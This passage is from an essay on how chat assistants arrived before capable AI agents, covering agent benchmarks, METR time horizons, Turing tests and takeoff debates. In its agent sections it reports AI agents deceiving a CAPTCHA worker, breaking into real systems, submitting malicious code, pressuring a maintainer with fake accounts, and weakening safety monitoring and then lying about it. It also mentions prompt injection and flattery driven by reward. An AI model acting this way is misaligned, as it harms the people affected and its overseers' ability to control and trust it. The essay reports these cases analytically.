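The clearest exception was Holden Karnofsky, then one of the two heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and there is no reason for it to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

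Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so he thought they could leave out the part that acts. He argued that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because nearly all existing software could run that way. He also expected the important kinds of self-improvement to arrive with or after strong AI, whereas the seed AI plan put self-improvement first.

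In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that the proposal understated the difficulty, most of which lay in four parts that nobody knew how to build. The tool would have to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain it. Explaining could be the hardest. If someone asks Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If developers scored explanations by how happy they made people, the system would be under pressure to please people by any means that worked.

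Yudkowsky also disputed that advice was the natural form for software. People keep a human in the loop mainly when the machine can't yet do the job without one. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without their owners' approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them.

ChatGPT looked a lot like Karnofsky's tool, since it gave advice and a person decided what to do with it. But it did not work by scoring a list of actions and reporting the best one. Of Yudkowsky's four missing parts, pretraining had supplied much of two, understanding requests and explaining things, but long-range planning remained poor. His warning about pleasing people also held up. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a problem the company blamed partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up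 and thumbs-down ratings.

Yudkowsky was also right that developers would not be satisfied for long with systems that only gave advice. In a 2015 survey of proposals for controlling AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued that competition would tempt the owners of a question-answering system to let it act on its own, because a rival's system that did so would be faster. But none of these authors expected the advisory stage to begin with a text predictor.

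### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3 came out in 2020, but getting a useful answer from it took skill, since it only continued text. OpenAI's main remedy was InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022. Long Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 or so, contractors ranked several responses from best to worst. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people preferred.
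3. The team used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step.

The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If response A scores a and response B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent.

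People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and still did so 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, so most of the ability that seemed new to users was already in the base model, and a modest amount of training made it accessible.

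OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had trained a somewhat newer model in much the same way, adding conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's side and the assistant's. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Companies had been able to pay to use similar models for months, but ChatGPT was free, users didn't need to write clever prompts, and they could say so if they disliked an answer.

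### Agents from 2023 to 2026

Programmers tried to turn these models into agents almost immediately. AutoGPT appeared on 30 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4. It prompted the model for a plan and a command, ran the command, added the result to the next prompt and repeated the process. It attracted enormous interest, but it frequently repeated itself or strayed from its goal.

In a safety test from the same period, GPT-4 was able to deceive a stranger in one message but could not finish the larger task that the deception was for. The group that later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, checked whether early versions of the model could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers, and found that they could not. When the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it messaged a hired worker and claimed to have poor eyesight, and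 the worker helped. A researcher had to carry out the model's actions in the browser.

Tests of ordinary computer work record how quickly this changed:

| Date | Test | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | WebArena, tasks on copies of common types of website | 14% (GPT-4) | 78% |
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, fixing real software bugs | 2% (Claude 2) | – |
| October 2024 | OSWorld, using ordinary desktop programs | 15% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from screenshots) | 72% |
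| January 2025 | OSWorld | 38% (OpenAI's Operator) | 72% |
| September 2025 | OSWorld | 61% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72% |

Useful products followed in 2025. Operator used a web browser. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edited programs, ran them and read the error messages. Coding agents spread fastest, partly because programmers could inspect every change and undo it.

Agents for everyone else came in 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects.

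### Why conversation was easier to learn

People have written down an immense amount of conversation. Forums, interviews, plays, novels and question-and-answer sites all show one person responding to another, and the complete exchange is usually on the page. Records of long tasks are much rarer and leave more out. A programmer who spends an afternoon on a bug may publish a three-line fix and a short explanation, but usually doesn't record the files they opened, the guesses that failed or the tests they ran.

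Researchers could pay people to record such work, but this was slow. Mind2Web, a collection from 2023, contains 2,350 tasks that people carried out on 137 websites. OpenAI's contractors wrote or ranked many times more responses for InstructGPT, which could also build on all the dialogue in GPT-3's training text.

Recordings of experts also rarely show how to recover from mistakes, because experts seldom make the ones a beginner does. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, because one mistake leads it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more. A chat assistant, by contrast, returns to a familiar situation as soon as the user writes another message.

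Early models also could not take in enough text for long tasks. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words of English, which is enough for a question and an answer. An agent that read a few web pages or a long error log would lose its instructions unless the program around it kept copying them back in.

Companies also had a reason to start with conversation, because an agent's mistakes can be harder to undo. A user can ignore a bad paragraph but may be unable to recover a deleted database or a payment to the wrong person.

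### Small errors on long tasks

Goertzel's point about errors in long chains of reasoning applies to actions too. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an agent's chance of finishing a task falls quickly with the number of steps:

| Each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
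| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would seem excellent in conversation, where most exchanges are short. As an agent it would fail nearly two out of three 100-step tasks.

In a chat, the user also corrects mistakes along the way. If someone writes a small program in ten exchanges with an assistant, and each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35 per cent of the time. But a user who notices a wrong answer and asks again needs only about one extra exchange to finish the program. An agent working alone has to notice its own mistakes. If it makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent, and it finishes 90 per cent of 100-step tasks, compared with 37 per cent if it catches none.

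The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a language model's mistakes may not be. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of very simple steps and found that a model made more mistakes when its earlier mistakes were still in the prompt. One would expect this from a model trained to continue a text in the same manner. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the problem.

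### Rewards need some successes

Reinforcement learning was the obvious way to teach agents what the written record leaves out, but it works only if some attempts succeed. On a task of 50 steps, a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right completes about 0.5 per cent of its attempts. If the training method makes 16 attempts at the task, the chance that at least one earns a reward is only 8 per cent. A model that gets 97 per cent of steps right completes 22 per cent of its attempts, which raises that chance to 98 per cent. A fairly small improvement in the underlying model can therefore determine whether this kind of training works.

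InstructGPT did not face this obstacle because its reward model scored every response, so a slightly less poor answer could earn a higher score than a poor one. Each attempt also ended after a single reply.

OpenAI tried building agents before chat assistants. In December 2016 it released Universe, which let programs practise on games and websites by looking at the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. Agents trained from scratch almost never earned a reward on complicated tasks by chance. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project, said in 2025 that it had come far too early, because such agents needed to be built on a language model. By then OpenAI and others were successfully using rewards to train computer-using agents from pretrained models.

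### Measuring agents in human time

The best-known measure of this progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. It describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take people:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours would give two hours.
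2. An AI agent attempts every task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that curve passes through 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people on tasks they can do.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
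|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

ChatGPT was very successful even though the GPT-3.5 models behind its first version could do only about half a minute of software work on their own.

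Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to rising spending on reinforcement learning and predicts slower growth once that spending makes up a large part of the total.

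The exact figures are now much less certain than the direction of the trend. After METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. In January she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR has warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

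Outside statisticians have also examined the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

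METR's data also limit how much compounding errors can explain. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, the tasks it finished 80 per cent of the time would be about a third as long as those it finished half the time. In February 2026, before a correction in March, METR estimated these lengths for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 hour 3 minutes and 14 hours 30 minutes, a ratio of about one to fourteen. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for AI than others of the same length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

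### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are mostly programming problems that have clear instructions and can be marked by a computer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons also grew in other fields, but from very different starting points. Horizons were an hour or more for many reasoning and coding tests, but about two minutes for using a computer through its screen.

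In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the rapid growth continued for some abilities, but that models were weaker at judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task can be checked automatically, so it is hard to train models on them by reward.

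Results from workplaces are lower still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

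The numbers probably differ so much because they measure different things. Staff may give an agent vague or impossible requests, and METR leaves such tasks out. But OpenAI's systems also produced some of the mathematical proofs of 2026. Both findings would make sense if agents do best when a checker can detect their mistakes, because the checker then does part of what a user does in a chat.

### When agents went wrong in 2026

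Agents that could finish longer tasks could also do more damage. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports that the government did not hear of it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

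Several incidents began as tests of hacking ability. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own research infrastructure on 19 July, during evaluations called ExploitGym. METR investigated how agents reasoned and worked together in another hacking incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

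In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model used two of Bostrom's six superpowers, hacking and social manipulation, at an ordinary level of skill.

The resemblance to his takeover sequence is otherwise weak. These agents were mostly pursuing tasks people had given them, and nobody has found a long-term plan behind the incidents. The closest parallel is concealment. According to ABC News, OpenAI in October described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

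### What the order changed

Because chat assistants came first, the public had several years of direct experience with general AI before it could do much by itself. Politicians and journalists could try the technology themselves, and by October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's Sam Altman. In 2023, when the best agents still failed most of the tasks in WebArena, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, leading researchers warned in a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and the first international summit on AI safety took place. In Bostrom's sequence, by contrast, the public might learn about the AI only in the last phase.

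Developers also ran into some control problems while mistakes still did little harm. Users found ways to talk chatbots out of their rules within days. In 2022, programmers noticed that text from an outside source could override a model's instructions, which they called prompt injection. This usually made a chatbot give an embarrassing reply, but it can make an agent with access to someone's email leak private messages. Developers still haven't fully solved the problem.

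The arrival of chat assistants before agents gave people more warning, but it also brought money and competition that hurried development. ChatGPT's success alarmed Google into speeding up its own products, and revenue from chat helped pay for the computing that later trained agents. The public may still not see the next stage, because companies use their strongest systems internally before they release them, if they release them at all.

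The order mattered even though the gap was short. Capable coding agents arrived less than three years after ChatGPT, and consumer agents less than four, but those years included most of the public's introduction to AI and the first attempts to regulate language models. METR's horizon also grew about 1,200-fold between GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The short gap is still a fair objection to treating conversation and action as separate eras. Many early authors were thinking in decades, and on that scale the two arrived together. Narrow agents, such as trading programs and Go players, also came before both.

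The arithmetic of long tasks also suggests why the gap was short. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps. The second agent can do tasks ten times as long, though a chat user would barely notice the difference between the two models.

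## Why did so few people foresee it?

Many early authors expected full command of language to be one of the last things a machine would achieve, but chat assistants were fluent years before anyone could trust them with long tasks. That expectation may be why they did not look for general ability in language. Other possible reasons are that people in AI thought they would have to supply the meanings of words themselves and lacked the text and computers to learn otherwise. They also wrote mostly about what advanced AI would do once it existed and distrusted scaling up simple methods, but none of these reasons explains every author's failure to foresee it.

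### Language as an AI-complete problem

Researchers call a task AI-complete if they think it is as hard as building human-level AI. In 2014 Bostrom reported that many people thought common sense and language understanding were AI-complete. He added that anyone who built an AI with an adult's understanding of language would in all likelihood either have general AI already or be "a very short step" from it. On this view, a project that started with language would be tackling the hardest part first.

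The term borrows from complexity theory, where one problem reduces to another if a solution to the second also gives you a solution to the first. Squaring reduces to multiplication because anyone who can multiply can multiply a number by itself. In 2014 a member of Katja Grace's reading group on the book objected that nobody had described such a reduction for language, which would turn an AI that understood language perfectly into one that could prove theorems or do philosophy. The commenter guessed that it would involve teaching the AI in ordinary words, as one teaches a child. The usual argument seemed to be only that language and AI were both very hard, so they must be the same problem.

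The commenter also noticed that "AI-complete" can mean either that programmers won't solve a problem before they have general AI, or that they could reuse a solution to build general AI. The commenter expected the first to be true of perfect machine translation and doubted the second. Someone else replied that translation programs might become perfect just by finding patterns in a massive collection of translations, and that this would not count as understanding. Neither suggested that finding patterns in enough text might produce understanding.

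Bostrom discussed a warning example in the same chapter. Several experts in the late 1950s thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough for chess. He speculated that a surprisingly simple algorithm might also be enough for general reasoning, or for a key part of programming, but he did not extend the idea to language.

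Still, some researchers who believed that language was AI-complete saw that as a reason to study it. Mahoney and Hutter thought that predicting text extremely well would take human-level understanding, and they concluded that researchers should work on text prediction.

### What the Turing tests measured

Turing's test is the obvious way to check how well machines have mastered conversation. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen had people chat online with either a person or a machine and say which it was. They repeated this under more controlled conditions in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was the person, so a machine that judges could not tell from a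 person would be picked half the time.

| Year | Best AI system | Judges took it for human | Judges took its human rivals for human | Judges took ELIZA for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 22% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 22% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% | 23% |

*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's five-minute figure comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was never his standard for passing. He expected an average judge to have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Judges were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5's character.

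Later tests gave mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 could not decide. People did better with speech in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where they could tell whether a dialogue involved a machine about 73 per cent of the time.

None of this shows an adult's understanding of language, because the judges hardly tested for it. In the 2025 experiment, the typical game had eight messages. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, and the prompt for GPT-4.5's character told it not to have broad knowledge of the world. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.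 Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of how human a system seems rather than of intelligence.

GPT-4.5 is a good example of language ability improving without a similar improvement in other skills. According to press reports quoted in *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, OpenAI staff found in late 2024 that a new model, code-named Orion and later released as GPT-4.5, was better at language than earlier models but perhaps no better at programming. The company's best computer-using agent at the time still failed most of the tasks in a standard test of ordinary desktop work.

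Bostrom's "short step" from conversation to general ability isn't complete, because AI systems still can't do everything an employee does. But they proved famous theorems about three and a half years after GPT-4 came out, and about a year and a half after GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. That is quick by the standards of his book, whose experts were thinking in decades. His claim was a better forecast of the time than one might expect, but a worse description of the work, because developers needed a great deal of reinforcement learning and computing power to get from fluent conversation to reliable research.

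One could defend the claim completely by saying that no model yet understands language as an adult does, but this would make the claim useless for forecasting, because nobody could recognise that understanding until the machine could also do everything else.

Yudkowsky made a related guess in late 2021, in a written discussion of AI progress with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo asked what would happen if GPT-3's successors could hold their own against a professor of economics. Yudkowsky thought they might do so by using arguments they had read on the Internet and still be unable to do science. But he said it would be "quite weird" if there were a long period when AI systems could converse like people and run their own companies but were not much good at science. Events have mostly borne this out, since the models that could converse but were weak at science couldn't run a company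 either.

### Meaning put in by hand

The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in 1983. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), he admits that he got the relationship between words and meaning backwards. He had assumed, as he says most people in AI did, that somebody would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. A language model is never given anything like a dictionary, and it develops its own way of representing meaning as it gets better at predicting the next word.

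Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that a system with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" works much better. Hinton then corrected himself, saying that the system does have a lot of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". Wright thinks the power of today's models was already implicit in the approach in 1983, but he doubts that even Hinton fully understood it then.

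Wright is remembering his assumptions forty years later, but the record of the 1980s supports him. Companies and universities built hundreds of expert systems, programs that drew simple conclusions from facts and rules that specialists had dictated, and Lenat started Cyc in the same period. Those assumptions are a much weaker explanation for what people missed in 2008 or 2014, because Yudkowsky had already dismissed typed-in facts as fake knowledge, and Bostrom knew of translation programs whose makers did not speak the languages involved.

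The assumption survived in a milder form. By then few people working on general AI thought a programmer had to define "hamburger", but many still thought the machine would have to see one, or at least handle a simulated one. On this view, text served to label what the machine had already learned elsewhere.

### Missing text, computers and methods

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once had what he called the "naive idea" that a big enough neural network might learn by chance to picture things. According to *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024), he gave up the idea after the 1950s because he could not afford a few million neurons.

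For a long time, computers were too slow to train a model like GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. In 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating, the fastest supercomputer had just reached about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, it would have needed nearly ten years to train GPT-3. Reddit, whose links OpenAI used to find GPT-2's training pages, opened only in 2005, and the transformer did not exist until 2017.

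This explains why nobody built a large language model in 2008, but not why nobody described one, since these authors were willing to write about machines that did not exist. Hanson worked out what copied brains would earn, although no scanner could copy a brain. Moravec calculated in 1998 how powerful cheap computers would be in the 2020s. He was about right, and he could have asked what such a computer might learn from a library's worth of text.

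Lack of evidence seems to me a more convincing explanation than lack of computing power. Without fast computers, nobody could see that text prediction improved with size. The Toronto network of 2011 wrote mostly nonsense, and ten times as much text barely improved its score. Someone who looked carefully at those results would have had little reason to expect general AI from scaling up the same method.

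### Attention to the end state

Bostrom's book has fifteen chapters, and only the second surveys the routes to superintelligence. Most of the rest concern what a superintelligence could do and how people might control it. Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar priority. When Ngo asked whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI, he answered "not especially that come to mind". He thought such things were mostly unpredictable, apart from a "rare flash of predictability", so he did not expect to know them.

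That position is consistent, but he had not always held back. He had produced a detailed design in 2002 and dismissed neural networks in 2008. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the builders of cognitive architectures also missed text prediction, though they spent their careers on the route to general AI and paid much less attention to the dangers.

### Distrust of simple methods made larger

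The early history of AI gave people good reason to doubt that a simple method would keep working on harder problems. Bostrom gives the example of a program that proves theorems by trying every combination of five axioms. A five-line proof has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible combinations, which a computer can check easily, but a fifty-line proof has 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for any computer to check. Many early demonstrations failed in this way when researchers tried to extend them.

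The lesson from exhaustive search did not apply to neural networks, because training one does not involve checking every possibility. But it was reasonable to doubt that making models larger would work until 2020, when researchers first measured how steadily language models improve with size.

Researchers also resisted general methods for a less respectable reason, the satisfaction of building in their own knowledge. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* attributes this explanation to Richard Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

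Yudkowsky still had doubts after GPT-3. He called making networks bigger without any new idea "Stack More Layers", and told Ngo that he had specific ideas about AGI that went beyond it. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had made "something like an advance prediction", so Yudkowsky accepted GPT-3 as some evidence for Amodei's view. But he was not persuaded that a similar network with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a person.

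He was also criticising an estimate, based on comparisons with the brain, that training such a system would take 10¹⁶ operations for each of 10¹³ steps, or 10²⁹ in total. Training most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a thousandth of that. If they are near human level, he was right to distrust the figure. But developers reached this point with descendants of GPT-3 and better training, whereas he had expected a different kind of design.

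In 2023 he said he had been wrong. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was already past the point he had expected the approach to reach. He said one ought to notice that and say "oops". He told Dwarkesh Patel much the same soon afterwards.

LessWrong readers still argue about how much he conceded. Some think he expected neural networks to fail. Others say he mainly thought nobody would understand them well enough to make them safe. He was not defending the older approach of programming with logic. In 2008 he wrote that it would not produce general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon".

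Bostrom's later remarks are mostly about pace. In a late 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had unlocked new abilities and that nobody knew what the next step would bring. Two years later he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments", as Al-Sibai reports in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. He did not discuss how human-like the systems had become in either interview, although his book's warnings against anthropomorphism had prepared readers least well for that.

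### Did machine-learning researchers do better?

Bostrom reports surveys of four groups, who gave dates by which they thought machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. These are the median answers:

| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
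| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 of the most cited AI researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The most cited researchers were no bolder than the others, and Bostrom thought that all the groups gave too little weight to late dates. But these answers concern timing and don't show what kind of system anyone had in mind. A person can be right about the date and wrong about the system. For example, Shane Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, which looks impressive now, but he thought it would come largely from discoveries about the brain combined with reinforcement learning.

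A few people in machine learning foresaw more than the writers on AI risk did. Amodei was one, and Ngo remembered Paul Christiano being optimistic about language when Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018. The first GPT model had come out that June, and Ngo did not know how far the company's internal work on GPT-2 had got by the time of his visit. People who could watch these experiments had evidence that nobody had in 2010.

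Even they often expected too little. In late 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that larger networks and known methods would bring steady progress in areas such as proving theorems, but would not reach human level within five years. Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis almost exactly five years later. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, was still arguing in 2024 that models which only predict the next token were not the way to superhuman intelligence. The reports of disappointment with Orion came from inside OpenAI. Those doubts were partly right, since much of the progress that followed came from reinforcement learning.

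Text prediction stands out from the alternatives far more in hindsight than it did at the time. In 2014, someone looking for the most promising line of research might well have chosen DeepMind's programs, which had just learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen, over a network that wrote mostly nonsense. It would have been reasonable to give text prediction a few per cent chance of leading to general ability, but leaving it out altogether is harder to defend. It was not among Bostrom's five paths or the options on the 2009 conference questionnaire, and Hutter had been offering prize money for better text prediction for eight years when Bostrom's book came out.

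## Does the surprise weaken the case for an intelligence explosion?

The early scenarios left out text prediction because they were wrong about how machines would become broadly capable. Good's argument is about what happens after that, and it doesn't depend on a particular method. It requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, and further improvements that don't become too hard too quickly. A language model with a lot of post-training could be that machine just as well as a seed AI could.

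Later writers added claims that did depend on a method. If the right insight would let somebody write a seed AI on an ordinary computer, a small group might get there first, with little warning, and the result need not resemble a person at all. The record bears on these claims very unevenly:

| Claim | What the record shows so far |
|---|---|
| Machines that design better than people will set off an explosion | Very little before 2026, when AI systems began to speed up AI research noticeably |
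| It will start suddenly | Ability grew over several years, in products that the public could use |
| A small project could do it | The leading models came from companies with enormous computers |
| The machine will have an alien mind | It often behaves like a person, but its aims are less certain |

Anyone who expected an intelligence explosion because the seed AI plan seemed convincing should now be less confident, but someone who relied only on Good's argument has much less reason to lower their confidence.

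### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a year before GPT-2. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already change the world a great deal. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

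An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. The world economy usually grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than the world economy has ever grown. He called it slow because the strongest systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

The main counterexample to smooth progress was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains evolved from chimpanzee-like brains in a short time by evolutionary standards, yet only humans developed anything close to spaceflight. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build things. AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can, so he argued that usefulness should rise more smoothly.

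Language models fit this account well. Weak ones came first, people paid to use them, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing. Learning from human text helped by making early models useful long before they could do research. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that learning from human text need not stop an explosion at the human level.

But progress that starts gradually can still become fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The blog compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is also continuous.

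### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first, but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. He gave the example of Fermi's nuclear pile, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but produced hardly any power. He also pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, partly because regulations would stop earlier systems from changing the economy much.

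Christiano preferred to talk about the pace of research. He said that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He thought that when AI's contribution overtook that of people, AI's contribution would be doubling in about a year rather than in weeks. His gradual takeoff therefore still contains an intelligence explosion, but one that people can see coming. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

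They also disagreed about money. Christiano guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and that this might reach trillions. Yudkowsky replied that such a future sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view. Spending has since moved a long way towards Christiano's guess. Economic growth looks more like what Yudkowsky expected, because AI systems have proved famous theorems while world output has grown at roughly its usual rate. If a very rapid explosion began next year, it would count as fast by Christiano's test, even though useful chatbots came before it.

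### Improvement without a self-improving agent

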